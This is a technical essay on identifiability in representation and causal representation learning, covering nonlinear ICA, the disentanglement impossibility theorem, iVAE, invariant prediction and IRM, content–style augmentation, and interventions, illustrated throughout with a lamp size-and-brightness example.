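At every size, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so v is independent of size. With Gaussian noise, we can convert v into the standard Gaussian variable (z₂ − 0.8 z₁)/0.6, which measures how bright a lamp is for its size. We could instead start with brightness and compute how big a lamp is for its brightness, (z₁ − 0.8 z₂)/0.6. Either variable, paired with the measurement we started from, gives two independent standard Gaussians that determine the lamp and therefore the photograph, so we can't tell from the data which pair is the real one.

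With more variables, we repeat the step, comparing values of each new variable only among cases that agree on all the earlier variables. By Hyvärinen and Pajunen's theorem, such a transformation can turn a random vector into independent standard Gaussians while only rescaling the starting variable. The starting variable is arbitrary, so, as *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) points out, any observed variable could be one of the factors if we judged by independence alone, which is absurd. In a photograph, that could be the top-left pixel. Assuming non-Gaussian factors doesn't help, because we can reshape each coordinate to have any distribution.

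### The disentanglement theorem and a large test

In the 2010s, many researchers tried to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, so that changing one factor would change only one coordinate. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no method can do this for arbitrary data. Let z be a vector of at least two independent factors with a probability density. Then there are infinitely many invertible functions m such that m(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, but almost everywhere each coordinate of m(z) depends on every factor.

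The proof constructs these functions in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into a standard Gaussian value.
3. Turn the axes so that every new coordinate contains some of every factor.
4. Convert back to percentiles and then to the original distributions.

For example, suppose two independent factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one data point has the values 0.84 and 0.50. Converting these to standard Gaussian values gives about 0.99 and 0. Rotating by 45 degrees gives 0.70 and −0.70, which convert back to 0.76 and 0.24. Over the whole dataset, the new values are again independent and evenly spread.

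A method trained only on the images will learn the same representation whether z or m(z) produced them, and that representation cannot be disentangled with respect to both. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinite data would not help. However, the theorem is about arbitrary data, and real images might have structure that leads a particular method towards the right solution.

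Locatello and colleagues therefore tested six methods, all of them VAEs with an extra term meant to encourage disentanglement. They used seven image datasets with known factors, six strengths of the extra term and 50 random seeds, which set the starting point of training. They trained more than 12,000 models and graded them with six disentanglement scores. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed.

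The researchers also looked for a way to identify good models without knowing the true factors. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels had no clear relationship to model quality. The settings that worked best on one dataset, by one score, did at least as well as a random model in 80.7% of trials when only the random seed changed. This fell to 54.9%, hardly better than chance, when both the dataset and the score could also differ.

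The models were small and trained mostly on simple, artificial pictures, and the researchers fixed the six strengths in advance, so they may have underrated some methods. The results are therefore weak evidence about later systems. The theorem still applies to any method that uses only unlabelled, independent samples and makes no further assumptions.

### What breaks the tie

To recover the factors, a researcher has to assume something that the true factors satisfy and their remixes do not.

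One option is to restrict the mixing function. Weighted sums are the simplest class, and *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists wider ones that researchers have used, including piecewise affine functions, which are linear within each of several regions, and additive functions. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* proves that conformal maps, which preserve angles, are also identifiable.

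A realistic restriction that still excludes the remixes is hard to find. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the function must preserve both angles and lengths locally, it can only be a linear function plus a shift. Excluding the known counterexamples may not be enough either. According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026), a 2021 result rules out Darmois's solutions without additional data, but it is not known to give full identifiability on its own.

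Another option is sparsity, the assumption that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. Suppose two biological processes control five genes. Two genes respond only to the first process, two only to the second, and one to their sum, which makes six links between processes and genes. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each of the first four genes depends on both coordinates and the fifth on one, which makes nine. We can therefore identify the true processes by preferring fewer links. Moran and Aragam describe a theorem for weighted sums that requires at least two "anchor" variables for each factor, meaning variables that depend on that factor alone, but we don't need to know in advance which ones they are. Some sparsity results for nonlinear functions don't require the factors to be independent. But sparsity is less plausible for the lamps, because a change in brightness may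 affect nearly every pixel.

According to *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, the most common option is to observe an auxiliary variable, which is recorded alongside the data and changes the distribution of the factors. Examples include the time, the experimental condition and the catalogue a photograph came from. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2025) argues that real data rarely satisfy either the usual sparsity conditions or the usual conditions on how much the factors must change. It combines the two kinds of condition so that each can be weaker. Interventions on the factors and invariance across datasets can also supply the missing information.

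### The identifiable variational autoencoder

Khemakhem and colleagues replaced the fixed prior of a VAE with one that depends on an auxiliary variable u. Their model, the identifiable VAE or iVAE, assumes that x = f(z) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the factors and f never maps two different sets of factors to the same data. Given u, the n factors are independent, with the distribution

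p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] · exp[Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)]

Each factor has k fixed functions Tᵢⱼ, called sufficient statistics, whose weights λᵢⱼ(u) change with u. Qᵢ is a base shape that does not depend on u, and Zᵢ(u) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a Gaussian factor with mean 0 and a changing variance, T is −z²/2, λ is 1 divided by the variance, and k = 1. If the mean changes as well, k = 2.

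The central condition is that u must change the factors in enough different ways. There must be nk + 1 settings of u, numbered from 0 to nk, for which the matrix

L = [λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀)]

is invertible. Two factors with changing variances require three settings. Ten factors with changing means and variances require 21.

Suppose size and brightness are independent within each of three lamp catalogues. In catalogue A both variances are 1. In B the variance of size is 1/4, and in C the variance of brightness is 1/4. The weights are (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4), so the columns of L are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and L is invertible. If both variances were instead 1/2 in B and 1/4 in C, the columns would be (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the condition would fail. Size and brightness would then have equal variances in every catalogue, so we still couldn't detect a turn of the axes. In the original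 catalogue B, however, the turned coordinates u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.6, which violates the assumption that the factors are independent within each catalogue.

The proof begins with two models that fit the data equally well in every setting. It first removes the noise: if the noisy distributions match, the noise-free ones must match too, under a mild condition on the noise. It then takes the logarithm of the probability density for each setting and subtracts the equation for u₀ from all the others. Everything that does not depend on u cancels, including the terms for how the unknown mixing functions stretch space. Because L is invertible, the remaining equations give

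T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

where z̃ and T̃ belong to the rival model, A is a matrix and c is a constant vector. The last step shows that A is invertible. An arbitrary nonlinear remix has become a linear one between the statistics.

Further theorems remove most of the linear mixing. If k is at least 2 and the functions are smooth enough, the factors are elementwise identifiable, so each has its own coordinate. The same holds for k = 1 if the statistic both rises and falls, as z² does. But if the factors are Gaussian with a fixed variance and only their means change, the axes can still rotate, because shifting a round distribution leaves it round.

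*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that several other identifiability proofs use the same comparison between settings. In its framework, a remix of the factors remains possible only if the mixing function can compensate for it and the factors' distributions can do so in every observed setting.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five factors and 40 settings of u. It achieved an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two of its disentangling variants failed to recover the factors. The researchers designed the simulation to satisfy the theorem's assumptions. They also withdrew a claim that the theorem covers discrete data after finding an error in that part of the proof.

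The assumption that factors are independent within each setting also affects what a recovered factor means. If bigger lamps are brighter within every catalogue, size and brightness violate this assumption. Size and the noise in the brightness equation may still satisfy it, and together they determine the photograph. The iVAE could then correctly recover that noise, which is a lamp's brightness for its size and has a correlation of only 0.6 with brightness in the original catalogue. This recovered factor falls if we make a lamp bigger while holding its brightness fixed.

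### What a good fit means for a named feature

Suppose an autoencoder reproduces the independent lamps perfectly, and one of its coordinates, u₁, is high for big, bright lamps and low for small, dim ones. A researcher sorts the photographs by u₁, finds that they form a sensible series, and labels the coordinate "prominence". An equally accurate model has one coordinate for size, one for brightness and none for prominence. Neither the reconstruction error nor the sensible series is a reason to prefer the first model.

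Sparse autoencoders rewrite a language model's activations as a few active features. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about these features, which need not be unique or identifiable even if they are interpretable. Finding the same feature after retraining with several seeds would be somewhat better evidence than interpretability, since it would show that the result does not depend on the starting point. But all the runs share an architecture and training objective, which could lead them to the same wrong solution.

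The ambiguity may not matter for prediction. A linear probe can recover brightness perfectly from the turned code as (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and Locatello and colleagues found no reliable evidence that more disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. The ambiguity does matter when someone interprets or edits a single coordinate. Raising "prominence" by 1 while leaving u₂ unchanged increases both the size and the brightness of the lamp in the reconstructed photograph by 0.71.

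## What can invariance across settings identify?

Data from several settings can rule out explanations that a single dataset leaves open. In the two lamp catalogues with different spreads of size, the same rule predicts brightness from size in both, but the best rule for predicting size from brightness differs between them. Statisticians first used such differences to choose among measured variables, and researchers in causal representation learning now use them to recover unmeasured factors.

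### Predictors that work in every environment

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a way to find the direct causes of a target Y among measured variables X. They assume that for some set of predictors, the same equation holds in every environment e:

Yᵉ = μ + Xᵉγ + εᵉ

The weights γ are zero for all variables outside the set. The noise εᵉ is independent of the variables in the set and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the predictors may change in any way between environments. The direct causes of Y meet these conditions if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, because such interventions do not change the mechanism that generates Y.

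Invariant causal prediction tests every subset of the predictors. A subset passes if one equation with one noise distribution fits all the environments. The method returns only the variables that belong to every passing subset.

Suppose we want to find the causes of a lamp's brightness. For each lamp, we have its size and a light meter reading, which equals brightness plus an error of variance 0.36. Size has variance 1 in the first catalogue and 4 in the second.

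| Predictors | Best rule, first catalogue | Best rule, second catalogue | Variance of what the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.00 and 2.92 |
| Size | 0.8 × size | 0.8 × size | 0.36 and 0.36 |
| Meter | 0.74 × meter | 0.89 × meter | 0.26 and 0.32 |
| Size and meter | 0.4 × size + 0.5 × meter | 0.4 × size + 0.5 × meter | 0.18 and 0.18 |

Two subsets pass: size alone, and size with the meter. The method correctly returns size, the only variable in both. The meter reading is an effect of brightness, but a rule that uses it is still invariant across these two catalogues because the meter did not change between them. If a third catalogue used a worse meter, with an error variance of 1.44, the best weights would become 0.64 and 0.2, and the subset with the meter would fail.

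Taking only the variables shared by every subset that passes protects against such cases. The true set of causes passes with a high probability that the researcher can choose, and whenever it passes, every variable returned is a true cause. The researcher doesn't need to know which variables the interventions changed. However, the method may return very few variables. If the environments are identical and the data are Gaussian, every subset passes, including the empty one, so the method returns nothing.

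Peters and colleagues also applied the method to experiments in which biologists had switched off genes one at a time. In one example, the activity of a target gene varied more in the altered cells than in the unaltered ones, so the empty set failed the invariance test. After they accounted for the activity of a second gene, the difference was no longer significant. That makes the second gene a plausible cause, though a test can also miss a real difference when data are scarce.

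For the lamps, the method returned size, which is a cause of brightness. This is a problem for someone checking a concept label, because a feature that equals size is what the researcher in the first lamp example wrongly labelled "brightness". A brightness detector should respond to brightness, as the meter does, but the method leaves the meter out. We also can't add a catalogue with randomly set dimmers to expose the wrong label, because the dimmers intervene on the target, which the method doesn't allow.

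### Learning the features as well

Invariant causal prediction needs meaningful variables to choose from, and the number of subsets to test doubles with each added variable, so it is unsuited to pixels. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed learning the features while looking for invariance. Its standard example is a network that tells cows from camels by the landscape, because most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels stand in deserts. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country's photographs and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows is strong but varies, while the link between an animal's shape and its species should stay the same.

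Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every environment. With Rᵉ for the average error, or risk, in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being optimal on top of Φ in every environment e.

This is hard to solve because checking the condition means training a classifier for every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, treats Φ(x) as the finished prediction and multiplies it by a number w that is fixed at 1:

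minimise Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²]

If scaling all predictions up or down slightly would reduce the error in some environment, the derivative for that environment is nonzero and the penalty applies. The weight λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

IRM's condition is weaker than that of invariant causal prediction. In one of the paper's examples, a cause X₁ has variance σ², the target is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is the target plus noise of variance 1. The value of σ² is 10 in the first environment and 20 in the second. The best weight for X₁ alone is 1 in both. If we use both variables, the best weight for X₂ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, so IRM excludes X₂ and keeps X₁. Invariant causal prediction would reject even X₁, because the variance of the target's noise doubles in the second environment.

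Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits. The task was to tell 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even perfect digit recognition would give only 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits red or green. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test. An ordinary network achieved 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. The IRM network achieved 70.8% and 66.9%, not far below the 73.0% test accuracy of a network trained on grey digits.

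The paper ends with a dialogue between two invented students, one of whom points out that people look at a photograph before choosing its label, so the picture is a cause of the label. If the target is a concept label, such as an annotator's verdict "bright", rather than the brightness of the lamp, its direct causes are whatever the annotator looks at. IRM could then find the right visual features, provided the annotators judged brightness itself and all used the same standard.

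### Backgrounds that look invariant

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) examined when the objective has its intended solution. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that differs between environments. The input is an unknown function of both kinds.

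For linear functions, there is a proven sharp threshold in the number of training environments. If there are more training environments than environmental features, the best solution uses only the invariant features. Otherwise, the best solution always uses some environmental features and has a lower training error than the correct predictor.

Suppose, for example, that photographs have two background features, grass and cloud, each with noise of variance 1. Cows average 1 for grass and 3 for cloud in country A, and 3 for grass and 1 for cloud in country B. Camels have the negatives of these averages. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for cows and −4 for camels in both countries. The best rule based on the sum is therefore the same in both, so the IRM condition permits it, and the objective favours it because the sum improves the predictions. In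 a third country where cows average −1 for grass and −3 for cloud, the rule usually predicts the wrong animal.

Each new environment removes one such combination, but photographs may have thousands of background features. The digit experiment had two training environments and only one misleading feature, colour, which may be part of why it worked.

More environments help less when the function is nonlinear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. If there are many environmental features, almost all training inputs fall into the first region, so the IRMv1 penalty is tiny. In a sufficiently different environment, almost all inputs fall into the second, and if the background correlations are also reversed, the predictor is nearly always wrong. This result concerns the objective, so training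 might not find such a predictor, but a low penalty doesn't rule it out. The same problem affects several later alternatives to IRM.

Invariant risk minimization can fail on very simple problems too. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed that the practical version can miss natural invariances and do worse in new environments than ordinary training. The practical version is also extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

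### Content and style

Invariant prediction needs labels, and at best it separates features that have a stable relation to the label from features that don't. To recover a factor without labels, we can collect pairs of observations in which the factor has the same value.

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analysed such pairs in order to explain a common way of training image models. Engineers take an unlabelled image, make altered copies by cropping it or distorting its colours, and train the encoder to give the copies similar representations. The paper divides the factors into content c, which stays the same within a pair, and style s, which may change:

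x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃)

Two photographs of a lamp, taken before and after someone turns the dimmer, fit this description, with size as content and brightness as style. Training aims to bring the representations of the two photographs as close together as possible and to spread the representations of different lamps as evenly as possible. Without the second aim, the encoder could map every photograph to the same point.

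The theorem shows that the encoder block-identifies the content under smoothness conditions and with the right number of coordinates. This is because a coordinate that depended on brightness at all would differ between the two photographs of some pair. For example, the feature that is half size and half brightness changes by half of any change in brightness. Spreading the representations out ensures that the coordinates retain everything about the content. One version of the theorem covers encoders that cannot reconstruct the image. It helps explain the success of contrastive learning, in which a model learns to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones.

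Unlike the identifiable VAE, this method doesn't need size and brightness to be independent within each setting. The factors may have any joint distribution, and content may cause style, as size causes brightness. Since size is the only content here, the content coordinate is size up to an invertible rescaling, even though size and brightness have a correlation of 0.8.

But if the lamp also stays in the same position, the content is both size and position, and each of the two coordinates may mix them. The method isolates what the pairs have in common, even if the researcher intended something else. To isolate brightness, we would need pairs with equal brightness and different sizes, perhaps by swapping the lamp and adjusting the dimmer until a meter showed the same value. The model also assumes that every altered image could come from some setting of the factors, which may not be true after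 a heavy colour distortion.

### The invariance theorem

Two observations or datasets can share properties other than an equal value. Yao and colleagues proved a single theorem that covers several kinds of invariance and derived 30 earlier identifiability results as special cases. The table lists four of these kinds.

| Data | What stays the same | Example with lamps |
|---|---|---|
| Paired views | A factor's value | Two photographs of a lamp at different dimmer settings |
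| Datasets before and after an intervention | The distribution of the factors that the intervention does not affect | Sizes in a catalogue before and after someone fits dimmers |
| Time series | How a factor's next value depends on the present state | A lamp that moves along a track in the same way whether or not someone turns the dimmer |
| Several tasks | The factors that the tasks have in common | Predicting whether a lamp fits in a box and whether it fits on a shelf |

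The researcher must know which observations share an invariance, and in the basic version also how many factors it covers. Let A be the invariant block, z_A its factors and ẑ_A the coordinates of the representation chosen to match it. Write ι for the property that stays the same, such as the value or the distribution. The encoder has to satisfy two constraints:

- Invariance: ι(ẑ_A) is the same for all observations that share the property.
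- Sufficiency: ẑ_A retains all information about z_A. In terms of mutual information I and entropy H, I(z_A; ẑ_A) = H(z_A).

The invariance and sufficiency constraints are both necessary. A coordinate that is always 0 is invariant but contains no information, while an encoder that retains everything may mix size with brightness. Researchers can't directly measure information about unknown factors, so they use substitutes for the sufficiency constraint, such as requiring that the input can be reconstructed from the whole representation.

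The theorem also assumes that any smooth function of the factors, with as many outputs as the block has factors, breaks the invariance if it depends on a factor outside the block. The inverse of the mixing function satisfies both constraints, so at least one suitable encoder exists. Under the assumption, ẑ_A can't depend on any outside factor if the encoder satisfies the invariance constraint. By sufficiency, ẑ_A keeps all the information in z_A, so it must be an invertible function of z_A, and the encoder therefore block-identifies the invariant factors.

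The result fails without the condition. In a counterexample from the paper, the only shared property is that the first factor is positive. An encoder with coordinates z₁ + z₂ and z₂ can reconstruct everything, and its first coordinate may also be positive in both observations, even though it mixes the two factors.

The lamps show that this can easily go wrong when only distributions match. Take the original catalogue and one where random dimmers give brightness the same distribution as before but no relation to size. We want to recover size, but size and brightness both keep their distributions, so the encoder could just as well output brightness. Making the dimmers vary more, so that brightness has variance 4, rules out brightness alone. But the mixed coordinate 1.875 × size + brightness then has variance 7.52 in both catalogues. It is also Gaussian with mean 0 in both, so comparing distributions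 can't distinguish it from a correct answer. Setting the dimmers brighter on average would exclude every weighted sum that includes brightness, though perhaps not every nonlinear combination. Paired photographs avoid the problem because each lamp's value has to match.

Factors outside the invariant block generally remain unidentified. Pairs made by turning only the dimmer identify size, though an experimenter might expect them to identify brightness. The other coordinate could still be brightness, brightness minus size or many other combinations of the two, since the decoder can undo any of them. Yao and colleagues prove that the varying factors can be recovered if they are independent of the invariant ones and the encoder loses no information. This result doesn't apply to the original lamp catalogue, because brightness there depends on size.

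Combining several invariances can narrow the blocks. If each factor forms its own invariant block for some group of observations, we get elementwise identifiability. Some identifiability results do not fit this scheme. For instance, the proof for the identifiable VAE depends on how much the distributions differ between settings and does not need anything to be shared.

### Ninterventions

Many of the earlier results that the theorem covers assume that the datasets differ through causal interventions. Yao and colleagues tested whether the interventions themselves matter or only the invariance that results from them. They simulated three factors in a chain, z₁ → z₂ → z₃, and applied a change they call a "nintervention". It replaces z₂ with a new random variable, as an intervention would, but z₃ still depends on the old value of z₂.

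No experiment in the simulated world could do this. If z₁ is a lamp's size, z₂ its brightness and z₃ the temperature of its shade, it is as if someone turned up the dimmer and the shade got no warmer. In the simulation, z₃ equals z₂ plus 3 plus noise, and the nintervention moved the average of z₂ from about 0.2 to a value between 2 and 5. A real intervention would have raised the average of z₃ by the same amount, but the nintervention left the distributions of both z₁ and z₃ unchanged.

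The researchers passed the factors through a nonlinear mixing function and trained an autoencoder on data from before and after the change. They penalized differences between the two datasets in the joint distribution of two of the autoencoder's three coordinates, then tried to predict each true factor from those two coordinates. Averaged over three versions of the intervention, the R-squared was 0.863 for z₁, 0.872 for z₃ and 0.065 for z₂. The method recovered the two invariant factors fairly well and left out the third, even though the change made no causal sense.

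The test was fairly easy. The weight of z₁ in the equation for z₂ was 0.02, so z₁ explained about 0.1% of the variance of z₂, and there was little benefit to an encoder in mixing them. The change in z₂ was also very large compared with its standard deviation of 0.5. The scores measure the pair of coordinates as a block, so they don't show that z₁ and z₃ each had its own coordinate. But the experiment still provides one case of recovery without a valid intervention, which is all it had to do.

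Invariance can therefore identify a factor without showing what the factor causes or what causes it. Someone who assumed that the second dataset came from a real intervention on z₂ would see that z₃ did not change and wrongly conclude that z₂ has no effect on it, even though the recovered coordinates would be right. The factor-to-feature claim is better supported, because the coordinates depend on z₁ and z₃ and hardly at all on z₂. If we could change z₃ in the simulator, the coordinates would change too.

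An invariant quantity may not be one that people would name. Suppose a manufacturer makes each lamp design in two sizes, and both sizes share the same noise term in the equation for brightness. An encoder trained on these pairs would recover the noise term, because size and brightness both differ within a pair. As with the identifiable VAE, a researcher might well label the noise term "brightness".

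Yao and colleagues argue that a learned representation gets its causal meaning from the variables for which the researcher states the invariance. If those variables are causal, the recovered ones are too, and researchers can use them to estimate effects. The data can reveal the invariance, but the researcher has to justify the description of the variables from knowledge of how the data were generated.

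### An experiment with ants

The same paper applies the idea to a real experiment, using the ISTAnt dataset (Cadei et al., 2024). Biologists filmed groups of three ants to find out whether exposure to a chemical changes how often they groom each other. Because the trial was randomised, the average treatment effect would be easy to estimate if every video were labelled for grooming, but people had labelled only some of them. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) describes the solution, which is to train a classifier on the labelled videos and use it to fill in the missing labels. The records also include the day, the time of day, the batch, the position within the batch and the annotator, any of which could affect how the videos look or how people label them.

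A classifier can be accurate overall and still distort the estimated treatment effect. If it misses more grooming among treated ants than among untreated ones, the errors don't cancel when we subtract one group's grooming rate from the other's. The researchers therefore measured the treatment effect relative bias, which is the bias the classifier introduces into the difference between groups, divided by the true effect. If the chemical raised the share of frames with grooming by 10 percentage points, a relative bias of 100% would mean the estimate was off by 10 points.

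They used DINOv2, an existing vision model, to turn each frame into a list of numbers, and trained a small network on these to detect grooming. The training objective was variance risk extrapolation (V-REx):

Σₖ Rₖ + λ · Var(R₁, …, R_K)

Here Rₖ is the classifier's error in environment k. The sum rewards accuracy, and the variance term penalises differences in error between environments. The environments were individual videos in one version of the experiment and positions of the dish in another. In both, the researchers made the task difficult by leaving more data unlabelled than labelled. They trained 20 networks for each value of λ they tried, from 0 (ordinary training) to 10,000.

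With videos as environments, the average relative bias fell from 100% in ordinary training to 20% at λ = 100. Accuracy also improved at first, but both measures got worse when the penalty became too strong, because making errors equal then reduced the training loss more than making them small. In practice, a researcher has to choose λ without knowing the true effect. Estimating the bias on a small set of labelled videos was a reasonable guide, though in the version with dish positions it did slightly worse than choosing the model with the lowest prediction error.

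This is good evidence that an invariance penalty can help answer a real causal question. It is only indirect evidence for the theorem, because nobody knows the true factors behind the videos, so nobody can check whether the classifier isolated them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to V-REx, among other objectives, but those results concern new environments that differ a lot from the training data, whereas the unlabelled videos came from the same trial. Yao and colleagues acknowledge an earlier comparison in which no method of this kind consistently predicted better than ordinary training in new environments, but they wanted an unbiased estimate for one trial.

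The penalty also assumes that a correct classifier would make equally large errors in every environment, and the biologists would have to judge whether that is true. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the correct rule has an average squared error of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so V-REx would penalise it. If grooming is harder to see in some videos, a classifier that responds only to grooming will make more mistakes in those videos, and the penalty will push it towards responding to something else.

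## What do interventions on the factors add?

From photographs taken before and after someone turns a lamp's dimmer, we can identify the lamp's size, because it stays the same, but not its brightness. We also can't determine whether size affects brightness or the other way round. We can determine both from datasets in which someone has intervened on the factors. These datasets don't need to contain the same lamps, which matters in biology, where measuring a cell's gene activity usually destroys the cell.

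### Kinds of intervention

An intervention changes only its target's mechanism, so the mixing function and the arrows out of the target in the causal graph stay the same. For example, if brightness warms the lampshade, it still does after someone fits new dimmers. Interventions differ in what they do to the arrows into the target. The table shows four ways to intervene on brightness in the original catalogue, where brightness is 0.8 times size plus noise of variance 0.36.

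| Intervention | New equation for brightness | Arrow from size to brightness |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-only | 0.8 × size + noise of variance 1 | Unchanged |
| Soft | 0.4 × size + noise of variance 0.36 | Weaker |
| Perfect | Noise of variance 1 | Removed |
| do(brightness = 2) | 2 | Removed |

Some papers call perfect interventions "hard". Others call every intervention in the table "soft" because each one changes the equation, but here "soft" refers only to interventions that leave the arrow in place.

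An intervention can have one target or several, and the researcher may not know the targets. A biologist might know that one batch of cells received a drug without knowing which processes inside the cell the drug affects. Most of the theorems below allow for this and assume only that the researcher knows which dataset each observation came from. Knowing the target also lets the researcher name the factor whose mechanism changed. If we know that someone changed only the dimmers, that factor must be brightness.

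### Two factors and two sensors

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, solved the case in which both the mechanisms and the mixing function are weighted sums. Suppose that two sensors respond to each lamp as follows:

x₁ = size + brightness

x₂ = brightness − size

We see only the readings and don't know these equations. For each of our three catalogues, we compute the inverse of the covariance matrix of the readings. Semicolons separate the rows of each matrix in the table.

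| Catalogue | What changed | Inverse covariance matrix |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | [0.28, 0; 0, 2.50] |
| B | Size has variance 4 instead of 1 | [0.09, 0.19; 0.19, 2.31] |
| C | Random dimmers give brightness variance 1 and no relation to size | [0.50, 0; 0, 0.50] |

The readings are uncorrelated in A, so someone who had only this catalogue might well mistake each sensor for a factor.

The inverse covariance matrix is useful because it is a sum with one term for each mechanism. In A, the matrix represents the expression

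size² / 1 + (brightness − 0.8 × size)² / 0.36

If we change one mechanism, only its own term changes. Subtracting B from A therefore cancels the term for brightness and leaves

[0.19, −0.19; −0.19, 0.19]

Both rows are multiples of (1, −1), so the matrix has rank one. The changed mechanism therefore involves only x₁ − x₂, which is twice the lamp's size.

Subtracting C from A gives [−0.22, 0; 0, 2.00], which has rank two, so the changed mechanism involves a factor besides its target. That factor must be a cause of the target, and size is the only candidate. The arrow therefore runs from size to the target, which the original catalogue alone was not enough to determine.

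We still have to find brightness, because brightness plus any multiple of size would fit so far. The intervention in C was perfect, so brightness is unrelated to size in that catalogue, and brightness + c × size is unrelated to size there only if c is 0. The combination of readings that passes this test is x₁ + x₂, which is twice the brightness. In A, where brightness and size are related, the same test would have given brightness − 0.8 × size, which is how bright the lamp is for its size.

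With more factors, the method starts from a dataset whose difference from the original has rank one, because the factor intervened on has no causes among the other factors. It removes the direction found there from the remaining differences, finds another difference that now has rank one, and repeats until it has ordered the factors with causes before their effects. Perfect interventions then remove the remaining mixtures.

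Squires and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, this requires an intervention on every factor. For example, if we had only A and B, we could explain both using two independent factors, size and brightness relative to size, with no arrow between them.

### When the arrows stay in place

Suppose the new dimmers in C only weakened the link, so that brightness became 0.4 times size plus the usual noise. For any number c, we can define a false factor, brightness + c × size. It equals (0.8 + c) × size plus noise in A and (0.4 + c) × size plus the same noise in C. This also describes a soft intervention on a factor that size affects, so the data fit the false factor as well as the true one, except at values of c that cancel size's effect.

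A researcher who wrongly believed the intervention was perfect would choose c = −0.4, because that combination is unrelated to size in C. The resulting feature correlates at 0.94 with brightness in the original catalogue, but it falls by 0.4 when size rises by 1 and brightness stays fixed. In this example, the error equals the weight that the intervention failed to remove, so it would hardly matter if the dimmers had reduced that weight to 0.01.

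Soft interventions also leave some of the causal graph undetermined. Suppose brightness affects the lampshade's temperature. With one soft intervention on each of the three factors, we can learn that size comes before brightness and brightness before temperature. But Squires and colleagues show that we can't tell whether size also affects temperature directly, as it would if a bigger shade lost heat faster. We learn only whether a chain of arrows leads from one factor to another, which makes the first an ancestor of the second. If all the interventions are noise-only, any causal graph is compatible with the data, as Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*.

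More environments help recover the graph, but not always the factors. In *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) studied environments that may change every mechanism at once, as long as no arrow disappears from the graph. They prove that, for linear mechanisms and linear mixing, having as many environments as factors is enough to recover the graph exactly. The weights must vary enough between environments, and the noise terms must all have different distributions, with at most one Gaussian.

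The factors themselves remain subject to what the paper calls the surrounded-node ambiguity. Factor A surrounds factor B if A is a direct cause of B and of everything B directly affects. The recovered version of B may then contain any amount of the factors that surround it.

If size and brightness are the only factors, size surrounds brightness, because brightness affects nothing else. We therefore can't distinguish brightness from brightness + c × size. If brightness also warms the shade, and size does not warm it directly, size no longer surrounds brightness. A model that used brightness + c × size in place of brightness would have to make the shade's temperature depend on size as well, to subtract the c × size term. The weights on the false factor and on size would then have the same ratio in every environment, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. So it can help to include a variable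 that the factor we care about affects directly but that factor's causes do not.

Intervening on one factor at a time is inefficient here for the same reason. To expose a false equation with several causes, we need to see its weights change in several different ways. A single-target intervention changes the weights in only one equation, whereas a single varied environment changes them in every equation. Jin and Syrgkanis show that in the worst case, the number of single-target soft interventions needed grows with the square of the number of factors. They also prove that if all interventions are soft, the surrounded-node ambiguity remains for arbitrary mechanisms and mixing functions.

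### Recovering factors from photographs

A photograph is not a weighted sum of size and brightness, but two perfect interventions on the same factor make it surprisingly easy to recover that factor. Suppose that random dimmers set brightness in two further catalogues. Brightness is Gaussian with variance 1 in both, with mean 0 in catalogue D and mean 1 in catalogue E, and the sizes have the same distribution. For any photograph x, we can compare its probability density in the two catalogues. As in the proof for the identifiable VAE, the contribution of the unknown mixing function cancels, and so does the distribution of size. What remains is

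log [p_E(x) / p_D(x)] = brightness − 0.5

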